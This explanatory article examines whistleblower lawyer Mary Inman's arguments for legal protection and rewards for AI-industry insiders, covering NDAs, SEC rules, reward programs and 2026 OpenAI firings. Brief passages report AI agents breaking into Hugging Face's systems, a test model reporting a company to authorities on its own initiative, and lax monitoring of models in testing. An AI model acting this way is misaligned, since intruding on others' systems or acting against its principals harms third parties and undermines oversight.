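# Mary Inman's case for protecting and rewarding AI whistleblowers

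## Who Mary Inman is and how whistleblower law works

Mary Inman is an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, who are usually insiders reporting wrongdoing or danger at an organization to someone able to act on it. She is a founding partner of Whistleblower Partners, a law firm that specializes in representing them, and over some thirty years she has worked mostly on fraud in health care, technology and finance. She believes that insiders need a safe way to report what they see, and that governments enforce the law better when they pay for good tips. Since 2025 she has occasionally spoken about the people who build artificial intelligence. Her argument grew out of billing fraud cases, and it is not obvious that it applies to AI workers, because much of what worries them is not against the law.

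### Career and cases

Inman graduated from the University of Pennsylvania Law School in 1994 and clerked for two federal judges. She then spent a year at a large commercial firm, until a headhunter offered her a place in the new San Francisco office of Phillips & Cohen, a small firm that represented only whistleblowers. According to The Glass Hammer's 2021 profile *Mary Inman*, she had only a passing familiarity with the subject. She stayed for seventeen years. In 2015 she moved to Constantine Cannon, where she built up and led the international whistleblower practice. She worked from London for three years starting in July 2017, and later from both London and San Francisco.

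Lawyers from Constantine Cannon left to start Whistleblower Partners in March 2024. *12 Ex-Constantine Cannon Attys Launch Whistleblower Firm* (Sanders, 2024) reported the departure on March 21 and counted a dozen lawyers, though Inman remembers about thirteen. She explained the move on a leadership podcast, Conversations with Stephen Kamugasa (2025). Constantine Cannon had other practices, so it sometimes had to turn a whistleblower away because it already represented the company in question. She also thinks a frightened employee has more faith in lawyers who never defend corporations.

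Inman (2025) describes herself on Bluesky as a founding board member of Psst, a nonprofit that keeps a digital safe for workers' concerns. In 2021, she told The Glass Hammer how much she admired Callisto, an app that holds a student's confidential record of a sexual assault and can contact the student if someone else reports the same assailant. She wondered whether whistleblowers could use something similar.

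Tyler Shultz, one of Inman's two famous clients, worked at Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that investors once valued at nine billion dollars. He reported that its technology did not do what the company claimed. Outsiders had little chance of finding this out because Theranos refused to show real evidence that its machines worked. When the podcast's host raised the Theranos story, Inman answered that whistleblowers are a company's "best risk management tool". She cited research by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two business-school professors, who found that companies with busy internal hotlines were more profitable than companies with silent ones. The finding is suggestive, but good management might explain both the busy hotlines and the profits.

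The other is Frances Haugen, who worked on a safety team at Facebook. In 2021, according to Perrigo's *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, she leaked thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, showing how much Facebook knew about the problems on its platform and how often business reasons had kept it from fixing them. Such a disclosure is awkward for a lawyer because a company that knows about a harm and does nothing may have behaved badly without breaking any law.

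Inman has also written for technology workers who don't have a lawyer yet. She worked on the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide to reducing the risks of speaking up in the industry, with Ifeoma Ozoma, a Pinterest whistleblower, and The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers.

Her longest run of cases concerns Medicare Advantage, the part of the US government's health insurance for older people that private insurers manage. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each patient and raises it for each serious condition on the patient's record, so an insurer can earn more by making patients look sicker than they are. Inman's client Teresa Ross brought a case over this practice against Independent Health, an insurer in New York State. One elderly patient in the case had once had an episode of depression, which Inman connects with a death in the family. The doctor noted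 a sunny disposition at a later visit, but the insurer's coders still billed for major depression. The defendants settled in 2024 for up to $100 million, according to *Whistleblower Partners LLP*, an entry in the Chambers legal directory.

An auditor who saw only the bill would have had no reason to doubt it, but an insider could compare it with the doctor's note and say who had known about the discrepancy. Inman's belief that whistleblowers help enforce the law comes largely from cases like this one, where the rule was clear and the evidence was in the company's files.

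### Protection and reward

American whistleblower law has two separate parts, protection laws and reward programs. Protection laws forbid employers from retaliating against workers for reporting wrongdoing, such as by firing, demoting or blacklisting them, and let workers sue for the resulting losses. Under reward programs, a worker who brings evidence to a government agency receives a share of any money the agency recovers through it, typically 10 to 30 percent.

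Most countries have concentrated on protecting whistleblowers. The US and Canada also run whistleblower offices inside their enforcement agencies, whose staff vet tips and pass the credible ones to lawyers who can open an investigation. The oldest American scheme, the False Claims Act, goes further by letting a private person sue over fraud on the government, in the government's name, and keep a share of the money recovered. Congress passed it in 1863, after contractors had sold the Union army defective horses and gunpowder cut with sawdust. The whistleblower has to show that the company knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored the truth.

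A worker can qualify for an award without having a retaliation claim, and vice versa. Suppose an engineer tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that protects investors, that her employer has lied to shareholders about its product. If the SEC collects a large penalty and the employer never learns who reported it, she gets an award but has no retaliation to sue over. If the employer finds out and fires her, and the SEC drops the matter, she may have a good claim for the lost job but will get no award.

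Inman has also had a client whose career ended even though his fraud case succeeded. Darren Sewell, a physician, exposed Freedom Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer in Florida, and the company and its chief operating officer settled for $32.7 million. In *The Whistleblower Playbook*, a KQED podcast episode from May 2024, Inman described a client, evidently Sewell, whose job interviews went well until employers asked for references, after which no offers came. She called this "ultimately his undoing". Laws against retaliation give little protection when one executive privately disparages a whistleblower to another.

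Inman calls the odds of winning a retaliation claim in the United States "very dire". The employee has to prove that the employer punished them for the report, and the employer can usually give another reason, such as lateness that nobody had minded for years. Inman would like American law to follow the European Union's whistleblower directive and make the employer prove that it had a legitimate reason. Even that change would help only after the employer had retaliated. Sukey Lewis, who hosts the KQED podcast, had met prison officers who wanted to know they were safe before they reported anything, but the law gave them no such assurance.

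This is why Inman regards the reward as a further kind of protection. She likes how Susan Kramer, a member of the British House of Lords, came to see it, as closer to unemployment insurance than to a bounty. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but insurance pays everyone who suffers the loss, whereas a reward program pays only people whose information leads to a recovery, which can take many years in a large fraud. Inman also concedes that people with a financial motive do not make great witnesses, but she says that in 99 percent of her cases somebody else can corroborate the story, so the client never has to testify.

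### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower protections and rewards both usually depend on a violation of the law. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and recipient. Most American statutes cover reports of conduct that is illegal or that the worker reasonably believes to be illegal. Rewards depend on illegality even more directly, because an agency cannot collect a penalty for conduct that no rule forbids.

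A researcher might think that her company tested a new AI model for one week when the dangers called for three months. Unless a statute or regulation sets how long such a test must last, she has no legal violation to report, and the company may be free to fire her if she takes her concern to an official. If the company had told its investors that it tested for three months, she could report a false statement. Her protection would depend on what the company had said about the test, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was.

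The gap matters because outsiders depend heavily on what insiders tell them. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the government learns of it, and it expects whistleblower protection to be particularly valuable in AI.

Thirteen current and former AI employees drew public attention to the problem in June 2024 with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had earlier left OpenAI and declined to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*,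 a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), traces the coalition behind the letter to his public account of that decision. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that OpenAI backed down under pressure from press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

The signers said that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and that many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They therefore asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous route for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked the companies to let employees discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked the companies not to retaliate against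 employees who made confidential information about risks public after the other routes had failed. This last request is the hardest for any employer to accept, because it lets the employee judge when the other routes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin but acknowledged that the signers' contracts might have kept them from saying more. An outsider cannot easily test that explanation, because people restricted by contract would have written much the same letter as people with little to tell. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created an anonymous hotline for employees.

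The argument reached the US Senate that September. According to UntoldMag, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, asked for legal protection for insiders who report conduct that endangers the public but breaks no law. He also asked for a list of officials who could understand such reports and act on them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that vague laws discourage people from coming forward.

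A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was similar in some ways. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that three dismissed employees accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information. If such a case went to court under a typical whistleblower protection law, the employees would first have to show that they had made a protected disclosure. They would then face the problem Inman describes of proving the company's motive.

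### What she has said about AI

Inman has made few statements about AI, nearly all in 2025 and early 2026. Her profile page, Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman*, lists two events about compliance "in the age of AI" in May and June 2025, the first at a health-insurance conference where she was the moderator. In the Kamugasa podcast, from August 2025, she talked for over an hour and mentioned AI twice. She described, more or less as a joke, a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model told to act boldly came across fraud at a pharmaceutical company and tipped off the authorities.

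Inman has also mentioned Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who accused the company of taking copyrighted material and died in November 2024. The authorities ruled his death a suicide, which his family disputes. In August Inman named him among whistleblowers who had taken their own lives. She was more careful in September, when the news outlet RocaNews interviewed her about the case. In *Exclusive Interview on the OpenAI Whistleblower*, Frost quotes her as saying that she did not know enough of the basic facts to make a statement, and that his was "not, to me, the typical case", since he seemed to have resigned. Most of the interview is about how companies generally treat whistleblowers.

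Inman's clearest statement on AI policy is a Bluesky post from December 3, 2025, in which she wrote, "Transparency must come before trust in AI," and announced that her firm had signed a letter urging Congress not to override state AI laws. She also reposted someone else's praise for the whistleblower provisions in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. On February 26, 2026, the news site Rest of World published an interview with her headlined "The next AI whistleblower could come from anywhere in the world". Her firm's list of her press coverage and talks runs to August 2026, but no title after that interview mentions AI.

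Psst signed a second letter to Congress and was one of four groups behind Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a 2025 paper that calls for a federal law. These are the positions of organizations in which Inman has a seat, so they are better evidence of whom she associates with than of her own view of any particular clause.

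## Before speaking up: contracts, retaliation and finding other witnesses

An AI worker who sees something alarming has probably already signed papers that limit what she may say about it. In her February 2026 interview with Rest of World, Inman described several things that keep such workers quiet, including nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid a person to reveal specified information, and clauses that force employees to take disputes to arbitration. Companies also ask people to sign stricter agreements when they leave than when they arrived, and those who refuse can lose their equity. Some workers also have to consider their immigration status. Inman also believes the race with China has emboldened the companies.

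Arbitration matters mostly because it is private. A worker who has agreed to it takes her claim to an arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no public record, so the next employee with the same complaint may never learn about hers. Workers on visas also face time pressure. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses his job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but a retaliation case can take years.

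Companies present exit agreements when employees have the most to lose. A recruit who dislikes a clause can work elsewhere, but someone leaving after four years may have most of her savings in shares that she cannot easily sell without the company's cooperation. The point about China is harder to assess because it concerns executives' attitudes. Companies may well expect officials to be more lenient during a race with China, but they can enforce NDAs without one.

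### Rule 21F-17

In the US, SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, puts one firm limit on these contracts. Nobody may take any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The employee does not have to be right about the violation, and a company can break the rule even if it fails to silence anyone.

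The SEC made that last point in its first case under the rule, against the engineering contractor KBR in 2015. KBR had asked witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

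Other companies have broken the rule with subtler language. Some required staff to tell the company's lawyers if the SEC contacted them, and others made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint. Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, expressly allowed departing employees to complain to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC considered this an obstacle too, because awards give people a reason to report, and Monolith paid $225,000 in 2023.

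Monolith is the most useful precedent for AI start-ups because it was a private company. Private companies can also defraud the people who buy their shares, and the rule applies to them too. But a penalty the size of Monolith's, $225,000, would hardly matter to a company that raises billions of dollars at a time, though the publicity might.

The rule also protects only communication with the SEC. It does not limit an NDA when an employee talks to a journalist, an outside safety group or a friend. She might be free to give a file to the SEC and still be fired and sued for giving the same file to a newspaper. She cannot sue under the rule herself, because only the SEC can enforce it.

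### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Companies normally offer departing employees something extra, such as severance pay, in return for new promises.

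Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign, had 85 percent of his family's net worth in the equity, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Refusing left him free to criticize OpenAI, but an NDA still barred him from revealing its confidential information as evidence, which made his criticism easier to dismiss.

OpenAI retreated quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the nondisparagement agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, credited the company for the change. But he added that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

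In July 2024, whistleblowers represented by Stephen Kohn, whose firm is separate from Inman's, asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under Rule 21F-17. They alleged that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive whistleblower awards. If they were right, the consent requirement closely resembles KBR's statement and the waiver is much like Monolith's.

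OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. That change addressed only part of the complaint, which also covered consent and awards. The SEC rarely comments on its investigations, and no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. Bills in Congress would void some restrictive contract terms for AI workers whether or not the SEC acts.

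The Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers. It asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

### How retaliation unfolds

Retaliation is harder to predict than the terms of a contract, which a lawyer can read before her client decides what to do, but Inman told Frost that it tends to follow a "standard playbook". An employee reports wrongdoing to a superior, expecting the company to be pleased. Instead, her managers drop her from meetings, punish her for trivial things and try to discredit her. One large healthcare company responded to two separate complaints by ordering psychiatric evaluations. Attention moves from the wrongdoing to the person who reported it, which Inman calls "enormously disorienting".

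Retaliation can be petty. Inman recalled an official in the first Trump administration who had refused a security clearance to Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The official has dwarfism, and people began putting her files out of her reach. Retaliation can also end a career, as it did Darren Sewell's. Inman says too many of her clients with doctorates or senior careers in finance have become dog walkers.

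Whistleblowers often suffer at home too, where spouses ask why they could not have kept quiet. Inman believes the combined pressure can lead to suicide. She cited John Barnett, a Boeing engineer who died in March 2024 while testifying against the company and left a note saying whistleblowers need more protection. She declined to judge Suchir Balaji's case, but thought it did not fit this pattern.

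Inman's experience cannot show how often a report ends badly, because employees whose managers thank them and fix the problem have no reason to hire a whistleblower lawyer. But a worker deciding whether to speak up can fear retaliation even if she thinks it unlikely, if it could end her career.

Many insiders seem to have decided not to give their names. AIWI has documented six named whistleblowers from frontier AI and big technology companies and 16 anonymous cases. It observes that anonymous reporting through journalists came to far outpace public disclosure within a year.

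### Psst's digital safe

An anonymous employee may still be alone, and she may hold only part of the evidence. Psst, the nonprofit that Inman helped found as a board member, built its digital safe for people in this position. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* describes a "first-mover" problem in which everyone waits for a colleague to speak up first. Mark MacGann, who gave the Guardian more than 100,000 records from Uber, admitted that he waited many months for this reason.

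An employee visits Psst on her own device, because the service repeatedly warns people never to use their employer's. She writes down what she knows, however little, and deposits it in Psst's safe, which encrypts it so that anyone who steals or intercepts it can't read it. She can ask for free legal advice or an introduction to a journalist right away, or leave the deposit there until it matches another from the same organization. If there is a match, a lawyer can contact both people and help them decide whether to make a joint disclosure.

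Under federal law, a person is immune from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney if she does so solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover telling a friend, and it may not cover telling an attorney about something dangerous but legal.

Suppose an AI company announces that it spent two weeks testing whether a new model could help with cyberattacks. A test engineer knows her own work stopped after three days but assumes another team carried on. A product manager knows executives set the release date before testing began. A press officer has an email, sent before he had seen any results, telling him to write "two weeks". Each could think of an innocent explanation, and none could prove much alone.

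If all three used the safe and Psst matched them, a lawyer could talk to each separately and compare their accounts. Together they would have good evidence that the company had knowingly made a false statement. The lawyer could take it to a regulator or a journalist without naming anyone, and if the company identified and fired one of the three, the other two could still give evidence.

Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, says that it loosely modelled its safe on Callisto, the sexual-assault app that Inman admired. Callisto matches students who name the same assailant. The engineer, the product manager and the press officer would be harder to match, because they would describe three different events, and somebody would have to understand the company fairly well to see that these were connected. Gibson also says that insiders now hold "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle", partly because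 technology companies responded to Frances Haugen's disclosures by locking down information.

Matching also depends heavily on how many people use the safe. If ten people know about a problem and each independently has a 2 percent chance of depositing something, the chance that at least two do is less than 2 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it is about 62 percent. By late 2025, according to GIJN, Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe. These came from across the technology industry and from government. Gibson said the system had found at least one match, and she hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year.

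At that scale, most people who wait for a colleague will wait a long time. Psst can still give them a lawyer, and Gibson said most people who had come to it wanted to speak to one immediately. It helped Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, find a lawyer for his lawsuit accusing Meta of ignoring security flaws. In its first case, it helped a Microsoft whistleblower expose the company's AI contracts with oil companies. So Psst's record so far supports free legal help more than it supports matching.

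Encryption does little to hide the identity of someone in a small team. If four people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it narrows the search to those four. Three matched witnesses from the same team would not be alone, but they would still be fairly easy to identify. Secrecy can also make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee who sues generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had made a report.

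Waiting for a match with another witness makes no sense when the danger is urgent. Psst offers a number on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for people who need help quickly, and a lawyer might advise them to go straight to an official. They would then still be acting first and alone, but with better advice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Signal also came up in the October 2026 dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relayed reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety organization. If the reports are right, using personal phones and an encrypted app gave the researchers little protection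 once OpenAI could look at the phones.

The dismissals followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation. According to Huo, Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

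Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. In her account, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarized from press reports, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted when she asked it to remove that access. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

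OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported a company statement saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that the company keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

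The public cannot settle this from what the two sides have released. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so they have no specific charge to answer, but only the researchers have described what the company told them when it fired them. An employer can have good reasons not to describe a leak in public, but without details the remaining staff cannot tell which conversations with outsiders might get them fired.

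Whistleblower law probably offers the researchers little help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explained that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought it probably shouldn't, although he withheld judgment on the firings themselves. A company could hardly keep any secrets if each employee could choose which outsiders to trust. But Korbak says talking to METR was his job. If so, he was doing assigned work rather than blowing the whistle, and laws about protected disclosures fit his situation badly.

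Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case in a letter dated October 29, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked him to tell them by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter brought up two other employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Those two employees had raised their concerns internally, as companies prefer, apparently without much effect.

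Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's internal whistleblowing system works. In the summer of 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing organizations, scholars and AI groups started a campaign to make AI companies reveal more about theirs. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that announced the campaign, demands that companies publish their internal whistleblowing policies, along with reports on how their systems perform and what comes of the concerns people raise.

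The second demand is more useful, because a company can easily write a policy that promises not to retaliate. A worker would learn more from knowing how many people had raised concerns, how often the company changed something as a result, and how many of those people still worked there a year later. These figures would still need careful interpretation, since a company that receives very few reports may have few problems or may have frightened its staff.

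## Reporting an AI company to the SEC and other US reward programs

Inman thinks AI workers can already report many kinds of misconduct under existing law, including harm to investors, money laundering, antitrust violations, breaches of economic sanctions and wrongdoing tied to military contracts. They can also report AI washing, which means misleading investors or customers about what a company's AI does or whether it uses AI at all. Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind, but most of them offer whistleblowers a reward.

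| Misconduct | Example at an AI company | Where to report it | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to investors, including AI washing | Telling shareholders about safety tests that never happened | SEC | 10–30% |
| Money laundering | Knowingly moving criminal money through the company's payment service | Treasury Department | 10–30% |
| Sanctions breaches | Selling services to a blacklisted foreign firm | Treasury Department | 10–30% |
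| Antitrust crimes | Agreeing with a rival to fix prices | Justice Department | Up to 30% |
| Fraud on a military contract | Billing the Pentagon for work not done | Federal court, under the False Claims Act | 15–30% |
| Ethical or environmental harm that breaks no law | Helping an oil company find more oil | No reward program | None |

Some of these matches are loose. The antitrust program that the Justice Department and the Postal Service started in 2025 covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service. The Federal Trade Commission polices false advertising about AI but pays no rewards, so a worker who reports AI washing can generally get a reward only if the victims include investors or the government. Psst's first case, about Microsoft's AI contracts with oil companies, belongs in the last row unless someone lied about the contracts.

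A worker with evidence about a military contract can act most independently, because the False Claims Act lets her sue the company herself. Suppose an AI company charges the Pentagon $20 million for a system after certifying safety tests it never ran. She would have to show that the missing tests mattered to the government's decision to pay. If a court found that the government had lost the whole $20 million, the company would owe triple that amount, $60 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. She would receive $9 million to $15 million if the Justice Department took over the case, and $15 million to $18 million if she won it without the department's help. The court keeps her complaint secret while the government investigates, but her name usually becomes public eventually.

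### How an SEC tip works

The SEC's program suits more AI workers, since nearly every AI company raises money from investors and makes claims to them. The employee has to volunteer original information, meaning facts or analysis of her own that the SEC doesn't already have. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), some claims fail at this stage because the person came forward only after investigators had asked them about the subject, and others fail because the enforcement staff never used the material.

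A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously and still qualify for an award, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the program, requires her to file the tip through a lawyer. She must tell the SEC who she is before it pays her.

She then waits, often for years. If the SEC wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice and she has 90 days to apply for an award. Sanctions include penalties and any illegal profits the company has to give up. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects, and if several whistleblowers qualify, they share it. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower had pointed investigators to key witnesses and helped them prepare subpoenas, but received no payment with the final order because the SEC had collected nothing.

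The SEC presumes a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that amount is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against her. For larger awards, it weighs how significant her information was and how much she helped. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who helped build a misleading demonstration should therefore expect questions about her own role.

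In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The SEC's rules now require the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation. An engineer who complains to her manager on Monday, loses her job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday has no claim under the act. If she had written on Tuesday, she could sue, provided she reasonably believed that the company might have broken securities law. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who complain internally about fraud on shareholders, but mostly at publicly listed companies.

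### AI washing cases

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to improve its investment algorithms, but it had no such capability. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, so neither case could have produced an award. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company, without imposing a penalty. Presto's voice system for drive-through restaurants relied on people far more than the company had admitted.

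A larger case followed in April 2025, when the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the authorities, overseas contractors were making the purchases by hand. Insiders quickly notice this sort of fraud, which investors may never discover. All these cases concerned claims that the AI worked better than it did. Claiming that a model is safer than it is could mislead investors in the same way, but the SEC would have to show that the difference mattered to them.

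### Three cases with numbers

Suppose the company that tested a new model for one week, when its researcher thought it needed three months, told investors that it had tested for three months. If she reported this to the SEC in writing and the SEC won and collected $50 million in sanctions, she would receive between $5 million and $15 million. If the company went bankrupt after paying $20 million of that, she would receive between $2 million and $6 million. She would also be protected from the moment she reported, so if the company fired her the next day, she could sue to get her job back and for double her lost pay.

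In the second case the company tells the same lie, but the SEC settles for $900,000, so the researcher gets no award. If the SEC had also won $200,000 from the chief executive in the same action, the total would have passed the threshold and she could have received $110,000 to $330,000. Her protection is the same as in the first case, and it could be worth more than the lost award. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent eighteen months out of work, double back pay would be $1.2 million. But she would have to win the lawsuit, and Inman thinks the odds are poor.

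In the third case, the model is just as dangerous, but the company told investors nothing false about it. The SEC has no violation to punish, so there is no money to share with her. Her protection is also doubtful, because she needs a reasonable belief that somebody may have violated securities law, not just that a model is dangerous.

A lawyer would look for a statement that the danger makes false, perhaps in an investor slide deck or a customer contract. She would also ask whether the company works for the military. One law protects employees of defense contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to certain officials or to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. It applies even when nobody has lied, but it offers no reward.

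The third case is the hardest for Inman's argument because it is the one many AI safety researchers have in mind. A careful company can also make it more common by saying less about its testing. The SEC can more readily punish a company that makes false promises about safety than one that makes none.

### Private and listed companies

The SEC can pursue private companies such as Nate, but these companies tell investors less, and often do so in meetings that most employees never hear about. A listed company must publish regular reports and describe the main risks to its business, so an employee has many more statements to compare with what she knows.

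A stock market listing could therefore turn the third case into the first. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence is not fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule, though a company still may not tell half-truths. If a listed AI company warns shareholders that its models could one day escape its control when one already has, the warning might mislead investors by presenting a past event as a mere possibility.

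Anthropic is now publicly traded, while OpenAI remains private. In June, Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing but had not settled on a date. In September, Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026 and mentioned the work still to do on safety, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

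An Anthropic researcher who tells her supervisor that the company has misled shareholders about safety can now rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An OpenAI researcher with the same complaint would do better to write to the SEC first, because she may have to depend on California law if she complains only internally.

### What moved past whistleblowers

Rewards are worth paying only if they bring in information the government would not have received otherwise. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for evidence in 30 past cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each one, they read interviews and press reports and recorded dozens of details, including what seemed to have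 motivated the whistleblower.

Money played some part in eight of the cases, or 27 percent. At least 87 percent of the people appeared to have a moral motive, and a third or more also bore a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent (the record was unclear in some cases), and roughly half suffered career damage.

Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27 percent cannot show how much a large award would influence people. On that question, Beri and Baker rely on a review of experiments, which found that payment makes people more likely to report. They also cite a survey of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and stood to receive a share of the recovery. Those whistleblowers still ranked integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though few people would tell a researcher that their main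 motive was money.

The sample has other weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It has only thirty cases, almost three-quarters of them American, and the lists favor famous people whose reports succeeded. Employees who kept quiet or were ignored hardly appear. The retaliation figure might be too high for ordinary whistleblowers, since dramatic punishment helps make a case famous.

Beri and Baker propose a dedicated whistleblower office for AI, which would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay a percentage of any sanction. They start from the SEC's 10 to 30 percent but suggest going higher unless the sanctions are very large, because AI workers may be giving up unusually well-paid careers. The reward should stay below the sanction, so that a company and a whistleblower cannot profit by staging a violation together. They also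 want sanctions large enough to cancel what a company gains by breaking the rules. The office could reward only reports of broken rules, so it could pay for a tip about smuggled AI chips but would not help the researcher in the third case until a law set standards for testing.

### Objections to paying

The simplest objection is that rewards attract weak and false tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. That year it gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. It also barred five claimants from the program, which it can do to anyone who files three frivolous claims. Most tips earn no award, but some of these are true and go unrewarded because the sanction is under $1 million or the SEC already had the facts.

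Inman replies that somebody else can nearly always corroborate her clients' stories, but she chose those clients, so her experience is little guide to the tips that reach the SEC without a lawyer. Beri and Baker argue more convincingly that a false tip does serious damage only if it leads to punishment, because companies that expect to be punished whatever they do have less reason to obey the law. Sorting the tips still costs money, though, and Beri and Baker note complaints that the SEC leaves this work to a staff of 30 to 50.

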